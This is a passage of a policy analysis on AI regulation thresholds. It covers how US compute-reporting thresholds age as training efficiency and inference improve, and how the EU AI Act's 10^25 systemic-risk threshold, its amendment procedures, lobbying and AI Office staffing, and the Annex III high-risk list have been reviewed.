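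Epoch AI went on to estimate how many more models would exceed the threshold. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from investment, the price of computing and the length of training. It then assumes that other models will be distributed in size below the largest much as they were in the past, and counts those above the threshold. Its three scenarios differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them train models near the maximum size.

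| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

These counts include only models that Epoch AI considers notable, and they count models built on the same training run as a single model. A law that counted each version separately would cover more models.

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation was still using this projection from May 2025. Later evidence is ambiguous. The largest run known to Epoch AI in 2026 was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, whereas fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have produced a run of around 3 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. Larger runs may have gone unrecorded, because companies often don't disclose their training compute. Chips were also scarce. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer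 in 2025 that a run of 10^27 operations would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and did not expect anyone to complete one before 2027. The median projection may therefore be somewhat high for 2027, although even the conservative scenario has 61 models above the threshold in 2030.

A threshold that rose with the largest training run would cover far fewer models than a fixed one. In Epoch AI's median scenario, developers release only 11 notable models in 2030 that were trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Such a threshold would keep the tier about as small as Commerce expected in 2024, but the compute that developers could use in a run without reporting it would grow fivefold every year.

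### Smaller runs with the same capability

The threshold also ages in the opposite direction, because better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose a capability takes *C*₀ operations today and the requirement halves every *h* months. After *t* months it takes

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Estimates of *h* differ widely. One study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), found a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, which makes *h* about 3.6 months. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true yearly fall is between twofold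 and fiftyfold.

Grok 3 needed roughly 10^26 operations in February 2025. Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to match a given model halves every 3.6 months. At that rate, matching Grok 3 in February 2027 would take 10^26 × 2^(−24/3.6), or about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, including a high one from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

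| Estimate | Annual reduction | Halving time (months) | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, low end | 2-fold | 12 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Ho, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 | 10^24 |
| Ho, high end | 50-fold | 2.1 | 4 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2.0 | 3 × 10^22 |

By every estimate, a developer could match the 2025 model two years later using far less compute than the reporting threshold. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 operations, GPT-5 used about 10^26, so a small error in either estimate would determine whether GPT-5, one of the best models of its time, was above the threshold.

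The formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the savings are the same for runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found evidence that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the move from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Ho reports that in the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

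If that pattern holds for larger runs, small developers gain less from new methods than the formula predicts and will take longer to reach dangerous capabilities. But the paper extrapolated across five orders of magnitude just to reach 10^23 operations, so it gives only weak support for a slower rate near 10^26. Ho also attributes much of the progress to better data, including text written by stronger models, which small developers can use too.

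The two kinds of ageing require opposite corrections. To keep covering only the largest models, an agency would have to multiply the threshold by five each year. To keep covering every model as capable as those of February 2025, it would have to divide the threshold by ten each year, on Ho's best guess. After two years, the first policy would give 2.5 × 10^27 and the second 10^24, a 2,500-fold difference. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for lowering the threshold as efficiency improves, and warns that control through compute would stop working if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The order's instruction to update the conditions "as needed" fits either policy, so Commerce would have had to decide what the threshold was for.

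California's legislature faced the same choice in SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill. The version the state senate passed in May also covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, including efficient models trained with fewer operations. The final version dropped this provision and exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. As computing got cheaper, that exemption would have removed models from the strict tier, whereas the earlier wording would have added them.

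### Capability added after the main run

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, the long initial run in which it learns from a vast amount of text. In post-training they train it further, for example by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. This helped produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises research which found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. It also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by doing more post-training on a smaller model.

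Under Commerce's proposed definition of training, a developer would have counted the operations used in post-training. The total would still have understated the model's capability, because for a time an operation used in post-training added much more capability than one used in pre-training. Transformer reported in 2025 that this advantage was shrinking as post-training grew more expensive, so part of the understatement may have been temporary.

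The threshold does not count inference compute. *Beyond Training* gives an illustration in which a capability that takes 10^26 training operations with a single quick answer takes only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or try many answers and keep the best. Developers also make the opposite trade. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more training compute can cut inference compute by about a factor of ten. A company that expects heavy use of its model may therefore choose a large training run for purely commercial reasons, while one that expects little use may choose a small run and rely on long reasoning when needed. The two models could have similar abilities but fall on different sides of the threshold.

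Inference can also make a model more capable in use after the law has classified it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

A law could regulate inference directly, for example by requiring cloud companies to identify customers who use it heavily. *Beyond Training* examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that companies already used the basic technology for fifteen of them. These methods depend on cooperation, though. None worked adequately against a government running models on its own machines, and they mostly can't reach people who run a downloadable model on their own hardware.

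### The time a revision takes

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave a doubling time of seven months for software tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an analysis of METR's revised estimates from early 2026, found growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

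If time horizons grow tenfold a year, they triple in the 180 days that Congress once required before a new supercomputer notice level took effect. They grow about sevenfold in the ten months that Commerce took to get from the executive order to a proposed rule. Even if they doubled only every seven months, they would nearly triple in those ten months. These multiples can't be used to set how fast the threshold should move, because a model that can do ten hours of work is not ten times as dangerous as one that can do one hour. But at these rates, an agency could collect evidence on one generation of models and finish its rule after a very different generation has arrived.

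An agency could save time by putting a schedule in the rule, such as a threshold that falls by a set percentage each year. But Ho's range implies that the right reduction over two years is between fourfold and 2,500-fold. A schedule based on the wrong end of that range would soon be worse than none, so the agency would need a quick way to suspend it.

### Compute as a first filter

In 2024, Heim and Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter for models that regulators then examine more closely. Their defence did not depend on a close match between compute and danger. Sara Hooker made a more basic objection the same year, which *Beyond Training* summarises as the view that compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and much of a model's capability depends on how people use it.

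Events since then have mostly supported Hooker's description of the technology. OpenAI replaced a model with a better one that had used less training compute, and reasoning at inference became a normal way to improve results. *Beyond Training* finds that the literature has moved towards the middle position that a compute threshold is useful for initial selection but insufficient as a system of regulation.

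The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting scheme would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours for each company if 15 took part. Even with ten times as many companies, covering harmless models would be a modest burden for this industry. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error, and it becomes more common every year as the compute needed for training falls and developers rely more on inference. The argument for a filter therefore gives little support to leaving 10^26 in place indefinitely.

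Lowering the threshold also has a limit. By May 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10^23 operations. A threshold near that level would cover so many models that regulators would need a second test to decide which to examine.

The federal government has since tried a test that doesn't measure compute. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, relies on classified benchmarks of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, and developers take part voluntarily. Such a test can catch a dangerous model however little compute went into it, if the benchmarks keep up with models' abilities. METR warns that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and the same may be true of hacking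 skills.

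## The EU's systemic-risk threshold and the Commission's power to amend it

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines two kinds of test that the US government has tried separately. It puts a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, in a stricter tier if the model is as capable as the most advanced ones. It presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in Biden's order. The European Commission can exempt a model above this threshold, add a model below it, or change the threshold. US officials did not have a comparable range of options for supercomputers.

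The Act calls the stricter tier "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it. A company with a model in this tier must also evaluate the model, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

### How a model enters the tier

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This standard changes with every important release, so an unchanged model can meet it one year and fail it two years later under the same law. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of that article, capabilities must be evaluated using appropriate technical tools and methods, including benchmarks.

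Nobody can run such an evaluation before the model exists, so Article 51(2) adds the presumption at 10^25. A developer can work out its total from the size of the model and of its training data. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. Meta's Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

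6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations,

almost four times the threshold. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study that Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla wrote for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. (It shares a title and an author with Heim and Koessler's 2024 paper.) When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two usual methods of estimation can differ by up to a factor of two, which is enough to put a model near the threshold on either side of it.

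Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues asked when a company can be said to know that its model will meet the test. Three to twelve months before training, it knows roughly how many chips it will have but little about the model. Two to six weeks before, small experiments have given it a fairly reliable estimate. They recommend that the company notify the Commission once it has committed its chips to the main run, usually in the last two weeks before the run starts, because by then the estimate is good and most of the money is still unspent. A company that continually updates one model, without separate runs, may never reach that point.

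The company can contest the presumption when it notifies, but it must show that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. Guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 tie this argument to the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge. A company that notifies before training has no model to test, so it can only compare the planned design with existing models. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the systemic-risk tier.

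The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption doesn't cover, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. After six months, the company can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation, but it must give new reasons.

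The Act's standard moves with the most advanced models, but its compute threshold is a fixed number. When negotiators settled on 10^25 operations in December 2023, the two roughly coincided. GPT-4, with an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations, was one of the most advanced models in the world, and few others had crossed the threshold. Three years later, a model no better than the original GPT-4 would still be above the threshold but far short of the most advanced models. The Act would presume that it meets the standard, although by the Act's own definition it does not. That presumption stands unless the company successfully contests it, which corrects the error for one model, or the Commission changes the threshold, which can correct many at once.

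### What the Commission may change

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article cites algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as example reasons, and also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators. This power is broader than the one Congress gave the President over supercomputers, which covered only the numerical threshold.

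The Act also gives more detail than Biden's order did about the threshold's purpose. Its references to the "state of the art" and "the most advanced" models suggest that the tier should track the leading models, which would mean raising the threshold as training runs grow. The Act's definition of systemic risk supports this reading, because it covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. However, a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2024 can still do so after more capable models appear, which is a reason not to raise the threshold. Algorithmic improvements, the first example in Article 51(3), are also a reason to lower it.

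Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" update the threshold "when necessary", so it has a duty to update but judges when that duty arises. EU governments can sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden did so in 2014 because the Commission had not adopted a delegated act setting criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals, and the EU's General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had broken the law. But that legislation had set a deadline of December 2013. Article 51 has no deadline, so a government would have to prove that an update had become necessary, which is hard while experts can make a case for either raising or lowering the threshold.

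Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the legislature can delegate power over only the non-essential elements of a law, and it must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The Court of Justice treats provisions that involve political choices as essential. The Commission can therefore move the boundary of the systemic-risk tier, but it can't abolish the tier or create new duties for the companies in it. It is doubtful that the Commission could replace training compute with another measure, such as compute used at inference, because Article 51(3) allows it to amend thresholds and supplement benchmarks, and dropping the existing measure would do neither.

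Article 97 of the Act limits the Commission's power to five years from 1 August 2024, but the term renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposes renewal. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from every member state. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. They can block the act by objecting, but they cannot amend it.

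These steps take about as long as the 180 days that Congress once imposed on changes to the supercomputer notice level. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 in three months and a little over 2 in six. The procedure therefore accounts for a lag of about a factor of two. When a threshold has fallen much further behind than that, the time the Commission takes to decide whether to act is far more important than the procedure.

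The Commission can change a number much faster when it is in the Commission's own guidelines rather than in the Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model in words, as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The July 2025 guidelines add a rule of thumb that a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. A company that can't find out the original figure uses a third of 10^25 if the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, and a third of 10^23 if it isn't.

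Guidelines only set out how the Commission reads the Act. They don't bind the courts, so Parliament and the Council have no set period to object, and the Commission can replace them at any time. In a consultation paper of April 2025, the Commission proposed 10^22 operations as the mark of a general-purpose model, but the guidelines it published three months later used 10^23. It can't change the 10^25 figure through guidelines, because that number is in the Act.

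### Choosing how to update

Erben and colleagues recommend setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The alternative is to lower it as training becomes more efficient, so that it tracks a fixed level of capability. They would do this only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models, and they would rather deal with dangerous small models by other means. They thought 10^25 already covered too many models in 2025, including some from earlier generations that probably posed no systemic risk, and proposed raising it to 10^26.

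They then compare three methods of keeping the threshold up to date. A dynamic threshold would change without anyone having to decide, for instance by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. But developers couldn't plan around it, and it would ignore gains in efficiency. It would also give the leading company some control over the threshold. If the largest known run were 5 × 10^26 and a company announced one of 5 × 10^27, the threshold would jump from 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26, and every model between those two figures would leave the tier. If the company kept the run secret, the threshold would stay where it was and its smaller rivals would remain in the tier.

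Under scheduled reviews, the regulator would consult industry and technical experts once or twice a year. This would give it time to consider evidence on risk as well as compute, and how many models it can handle. But companies could time their releases and disclosures around the known dates, and the regulator could not respond to a breakthrough just after one review until the next. It would also have to set the threshold for future models as well as current ones. With reviews every six months, it would need to allow for training runs doubling in size before it could act again.

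Under ongoing assessment, a permanent expert body could move the threshold at any time. This would create uncertainty for companies, because a model could suddenly enter the tier without having changed. A developer might also reveal capabilities it had no plan to release, in order to prompt a threshold change that would hurt its competitors. The body would need expert staff and safeguards to keep it accountable.

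Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer ongoing assessment, because a permanent staff would notice changes in the relationship between compute and capability that a committee meeting twice a year might miss. It would also build expertise and contacts with regulators abroad. In their summary, they combine the two methods and recommend reviews every six months, with the option of calling one early.

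The Act is currently closest to ongoing assessment, because the Commission can propose a change whenever it thinks one necessary, but this has not yet produced a change. In 1999 the US administration committed to reviewing the supercomputer limit every six months, and by early 2002 it had raised the limit five times, including the July 1999 increase. Many of these decisions were poorly justified. The comparison is rough, because an industry with goods to export pushed hard for each increase, but it suggests that a fixed review date helps even if an expert body monitors the technology between reviews.

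Erben and colleagues estimated how many models would have passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Across the three dates, their confidence intervals ran from 25 models to 2,007. That range is too wide for a regulator to plan around, because a modest staff could assess 25 models but not 2,007.

They also warned that compute thresholds would become useless if companies kept an existing base model and improved it through post-training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this at the time, but OpenAI partly did it with GPT-5 in August 2025. The study concedes that its advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

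### Where an equivalent threshold would be now

If the Commission had raised the 10^25 threshold in step with training compute since December 2023, the threshold would be near 10^27 in December 2026. Fourfold annual growth would multiply 10^25 by 4^3, or 64, over those three years, giving 6.4 × 10^26. Fivefold growth would multiply it by 5^3, or 125, giving 1.25 × 10^27. The threshold would have passed 10^26 between May and August 2025, around the time the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August.

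Other policies give very different numbers for the same month. The table again uses 5 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4, the largest known training run, and Ho's best guess that efficiency improves tenfold each year.

| Policy | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower it tenfold a year, to hold capability constant | 10^22 |
| Keep the 2023 figure | 10^25 |
| Set it at a tenth of the largest known run | 5 × 10^25 |
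| Adopt the figure proposed in 2025 | 10^26 |
| Raise it fourfold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Raise it fivefold a year | 1.25 × 10^27 |

A threshold of 10^22 would be too low, because it is below the figure the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. A threshold near 10^27 would be too high, because it is above the compute of every model in Epoch AI's records, so the strictest tier in the Act would be empty unless companies have hidden larger runs. Known training runs have grown more slowly than the trend since 2023, which is why a threshold based on the trend and one based on the largest actual run now differ by a factor of 13 to 25. Erben and colleagues offer these as two versions of a dynamic threshold and suggest that the trend might be more robust, but so far it has been less reliable.

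A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would come close to the target of 10 to 20 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast in 2025 that such a threshold would capture 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. It also forecast that between 103 and 306 models would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of that period.

### The dispute over raising 10^25

Governments were the first to press for a higher threshold. In a January 2025 paper, France asked the Commission to update it before the duties took effect that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). The French economy ministry was trying to promote domestic AI companies such as Mistral. By July, Germany was also asking for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed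 on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief member states on its intentions on 18 September and preferred to handle the matter separately from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

Microsoft sent *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* (2025) to the German economics ministry on 23 June 2025. It asked for a delegated act raising the threshold to 10^26, if possible before August, and argued that 10^25 would cover less capable models than the legislature had intended. The paper doesn't name its author, but the Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's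 lobbying register, lists it as a submission by Microsoft's German subsidiary.

Microsoft called direct tests of capability the best measure in principle, but wanted them only as an optional alternative for now because benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack common methods. It also acknowledged that a compute threshold can miss large improvements made with little compute. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would not fix that problem and would probably make it worse.

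Some of Microsoft's other requests would have moved models out of the tier without changing the threshold. It asked the Commission to stop counting compute used to generate synthetic training data, which would lower the total for any model trained on such data. It also objected to the draft guidelines' proposal to add the compute for later modifications to that of the base model. Under that proposal, a small company could have taken a model just below 10^25, changed it slightly and become responsible for a model with systemic risk. Microsoft warned that companies might then avoid minor safety improvements to stay under the threshold. The Commission's definition of cumulative compute can therefore matter as much as the threshold, and the Commission can change that definition through guidelines, without a delegated act.

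In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that left the threshold unchanged. CCIA, the industry association that had lobbied for a higher supercomputer limit in the 1990s, complained that the Commission had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had still not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the following months.

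The threshold was still 10^25 in late November 2026. The AI Act Service Desk marks the passages that the 2026 amending regulation changed, and none are in Article 51. Its text dates from 27 July, but no delegated act appears to have changed the figure since then. A delegated act adopted after the end of August would normally still have been open to objection in late November. The AI Board, where member states coordinate on the Act, met on 18 November, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no discussion of the threshold in its account of the meeting.

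### Ten to the twenty-fifth or ten to the twenty-sixth

The best argument for 10^26 comes from the Act's definition. The systemic-risk tier is for models that match the most advanced ones, so it shouldn't include models that were outclassed years ago, and their developers shouldn't have to contest the presumption one by one. The Commission's independent experts reached the same figure as Microsoft, so support for it isn't limited to industry. A 10^26 threshold would also match the one in several US laws, which would spare developers a second calculation.

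The main argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 is that training is becoming more efficient. Even at the low end of Ho's range, where the compute needed for a given capability halves each year, a developer using 10^25 operations in December 2026 can achieve what took 8 × 10^25 three years earlier. That is about four times the compute used for GPT-4, the model the original threshold was set to catch. A new model trained with 10^25 operations should therefore be more capable than GPT-4, although it may be well behind the current leading models.

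A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is awkward because training GPT-5 probably used about that much compute. A small difference in how compute is counted could have exempted the model from every duty in the tier, whereas a threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have covered it.

One error is also easier to correct than the other. A company whose harmless model is above the threshold knows this and has good reason to contest the presumption. The developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no duty to report it as a systemic risk, so the Commission has to find, study and designate it. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the number of presumptions companies need to contest but leaves the Commission with more models to find on its own.

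Erben and colleagues briefly mention a possible compromise. If the threshold had to be lowered, the regulator could exclude older models by adding a condition on when a model was developed. The same condition could address much of the complaint about the 10^25 threshold by exempting models from 2023 and 2024 while still covering new ones of the same size. It isn't clear that Article 51(3) would allow this, since a date is not obviously a threshold, a benchmark or an indicator.

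On balance, the evidence favors a modest increase in the threshold, to around 5 × 10^25, over keeping it at 10^25 or raising it to 10^26. That figure is based on the largest known training run, so a disclosure by a single company could overturn it. The increase would also require the Commission to designate efficient models that fall below the new threshold, which depends on staffing.

### How many models and how many officials

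By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch searched common benchmarks and leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, for models that scored as well as the weakest ones known to exceed the threshold, such as the original GPT-4. This method becomes less reliable over time because more efficient training lets smaller models reach the same scores.

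The count is close to the bottom of the range that Erben and colleagues gave for the period. Developers announced roughly two such models a month during 2024. At that rate, the total would reach about 66 by December 2026, or more if the pace increased. Some of the models counted may not be on the EU market, and some companies have withdrawn their older models.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing the New York Times, put the Office's AI safety unit at about 40 people in the autumn. If 36 people divided their time evenly among the top 10 to 20 models, each model would get the equivalent of two to four full-time staff.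 If they covered 66 models, each would get about half of one person's time.

Erben and colleagues treat this as a reason for a higher threshold, and it has some force. But the Act requires companies, rather than officials, to evaluate every model in the tier, and the Office can choose which results to examine. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for those whose models were in the systemic-risk tier. Sending the same questions to 60 companies takes little more work than sending them to 20, although reading the answers properly takes more.

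The shortage of staff matters most for individual decisions. Officials have to test a company's claims about its own model to rule on a rebuttal, and they have to build the case themselves from the criteria in Annex XIII to designate a model. They also have to check the compute figure, because companies calculate and report it themselves. Uuk reports that in November 2026 three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify such claims. An office of 40 people can make only a few such decisions each year, so the threshold in Article 51 will determine how most models are classified, whether or not it still reflects the state of the art.

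## The EU's list of high-risk uses, its reviews and the 2026 amendment

The AI Act's compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Act sorts most other AI by purpose. A system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants, even if it runs on a laptop. Such a list doesn't go out of date when chips get cheaper, but it does when companies find new uses for AI, because an unlisted harmful use falls outside the high-risk tier.

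Annex III has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area lists specific uses. Those under essential services include credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Article 6 also classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under the EU product laws in Annex I. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data and make human oversight possible.

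Article 6 exempts a listed system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, points out departures from a person's usual decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. Software that files job applications by department could qualify, but not software that ranks the applicants. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

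The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt. A developer that contests the 10^25 presumption has to persuade the Commission, but the provider of a hiring tool only has to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the legislature kept a simpler version. Self-assessment spares officials many decisions, but it leaves room for the self-serving bias that Korobkin describes. The Commission can add, change or delete grounds for exemption by delegated act if it has concrete and reliable evidence for doing so.

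### New uses and new areas

Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III, or modify an existing one, by delegated act. According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least equal to that of uses already listed. The Commission judges the risk from factors such as how widely companies use the system, what data it processes, and how severe and reversible the harm could be. To remove a use, the Commission must show that it no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall protection under EU law.

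The second condition is a comparison, so the result depends partly on which listed uses the Commission chooses for it. The Commission compared cameras that detect traffic offences with the police uses on the list and declined to add the cameras. Traffic offences mostly lead to administrative penalties, which the Commission considered less intrusive than criminal ones.

The Commission could probably add debt collection, including AI that energy companies might use to decide which customers in arrears to disconnect or take to court. Respondents to a 2025 consultation asked the Commission to list such systems, and it agreed that they could fall under essential services or justice, so they probably meet the first condition. For the second, the obvious comparison is with credit scoring, where an error can prevent someone from getting a loan, whereas a wrong disconnection can leave a family without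 heating. If the Commission could show that these systems are common and cause comparable harm, it could list them without new legislation. So far it has only promised to monitor them.

A chatbot sold as a friend would be harder to add, even with strong evidence that it worsened its users' depression, because companionship does not belong to any of the eight areas. The Commission can't create a ninth, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. Some of these products are already covered in other ways. A chatbot marketed as treatment for a mental illness is probably a medical device, and one that reads its users' emotions is high-risk. The Commission found that most other self-help chatbots fit no listed use, although it left open whether an existing area could cover some of them.

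### What the Commission must review

The European Commission's online copy of *Article 112* sets out a series of reviews. The table shows the main ones, all of which go to Parliament and the Council.

| Subject | When | How the EU can act on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | every year | delegated act |
| Prohibited practices | every year | new legislation |
| Areas in Annex III | by 2 August 2028, then every four years | new legislation |
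| Systems with transparency duties | by 2 August 2028, then every four years | new legislation |
| Supervision and governance | by 2 August 2028, then every four years | new legislation |
| The Act as a whole | by 2 August 2029, then every four years | new legislation for most of it |

Article 112 does not mention the 10^25 threshold. The first scheduled review that would have to cover it is the general one due by August 2029.

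The Commission finished its first annual review on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force, and left Annex III unchanged. It said the next review was due in 2026, but it does not appear to have published one by early December.

The evidence was already old when the review appeared. The Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It studied about 30% of them more closely, and a third of those (about 380) probably belonged to an area in Annex III. Many of these were already covered by a listed use, but a considerable number were not clearly covered, including many political disinformation campaigns, which belong to the area that includes democratic processes.

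The Commission also received 547 responses to its consultation. About a fifth suggested adding to Annex III or questioned whether it needed new areas. The Commission described a substantial number of respondents as satisfied with the list, but that number included everyone who left the question blank. Respondents pointed to gaps such as tenant screening and car insurance, which the Commission will monitor.

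Many member states thought it too early to change the list, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply and the Commission had not published its guidelines on classification. This is a good reason to be cautious about removing uses, but a weaker reason not to add them. Article 7 requires an assessment of how much harm a system could do, and incidents can provide evidence of that before anyone enforces the Act. The argument could also delay changes for years. The duties for listed uses now start in December 2027, so the reviews due in 2026 and 2027 will also take place before there is any experience of enforcement.

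The review identified one gap in the prohibited practices. The Act did not ban AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Only the legislature could add this ban, which it did in the 2026 amendment. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The review probably had little influence on the ban, because Parliament approved the amendment only 27 days after the review was finished. The Commission did not change the list of high-risk uses, which it had the power to amend itself.

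### From a conditional start to fixed dates

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also postponed the high-risk duties. Many of the national authorities that would enforce them were not in place on time, and the harmonised standards meant to help companies comply were late. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, explains that a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, a company has to work out for itself what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and officials may disagree.

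The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of support, such as standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines. Once the Commission decided that enough support was available, the duties would begin six months later for the uses in Annex III and twelve months later for products under Annex I. Without a decision, they would still begin on a set date.

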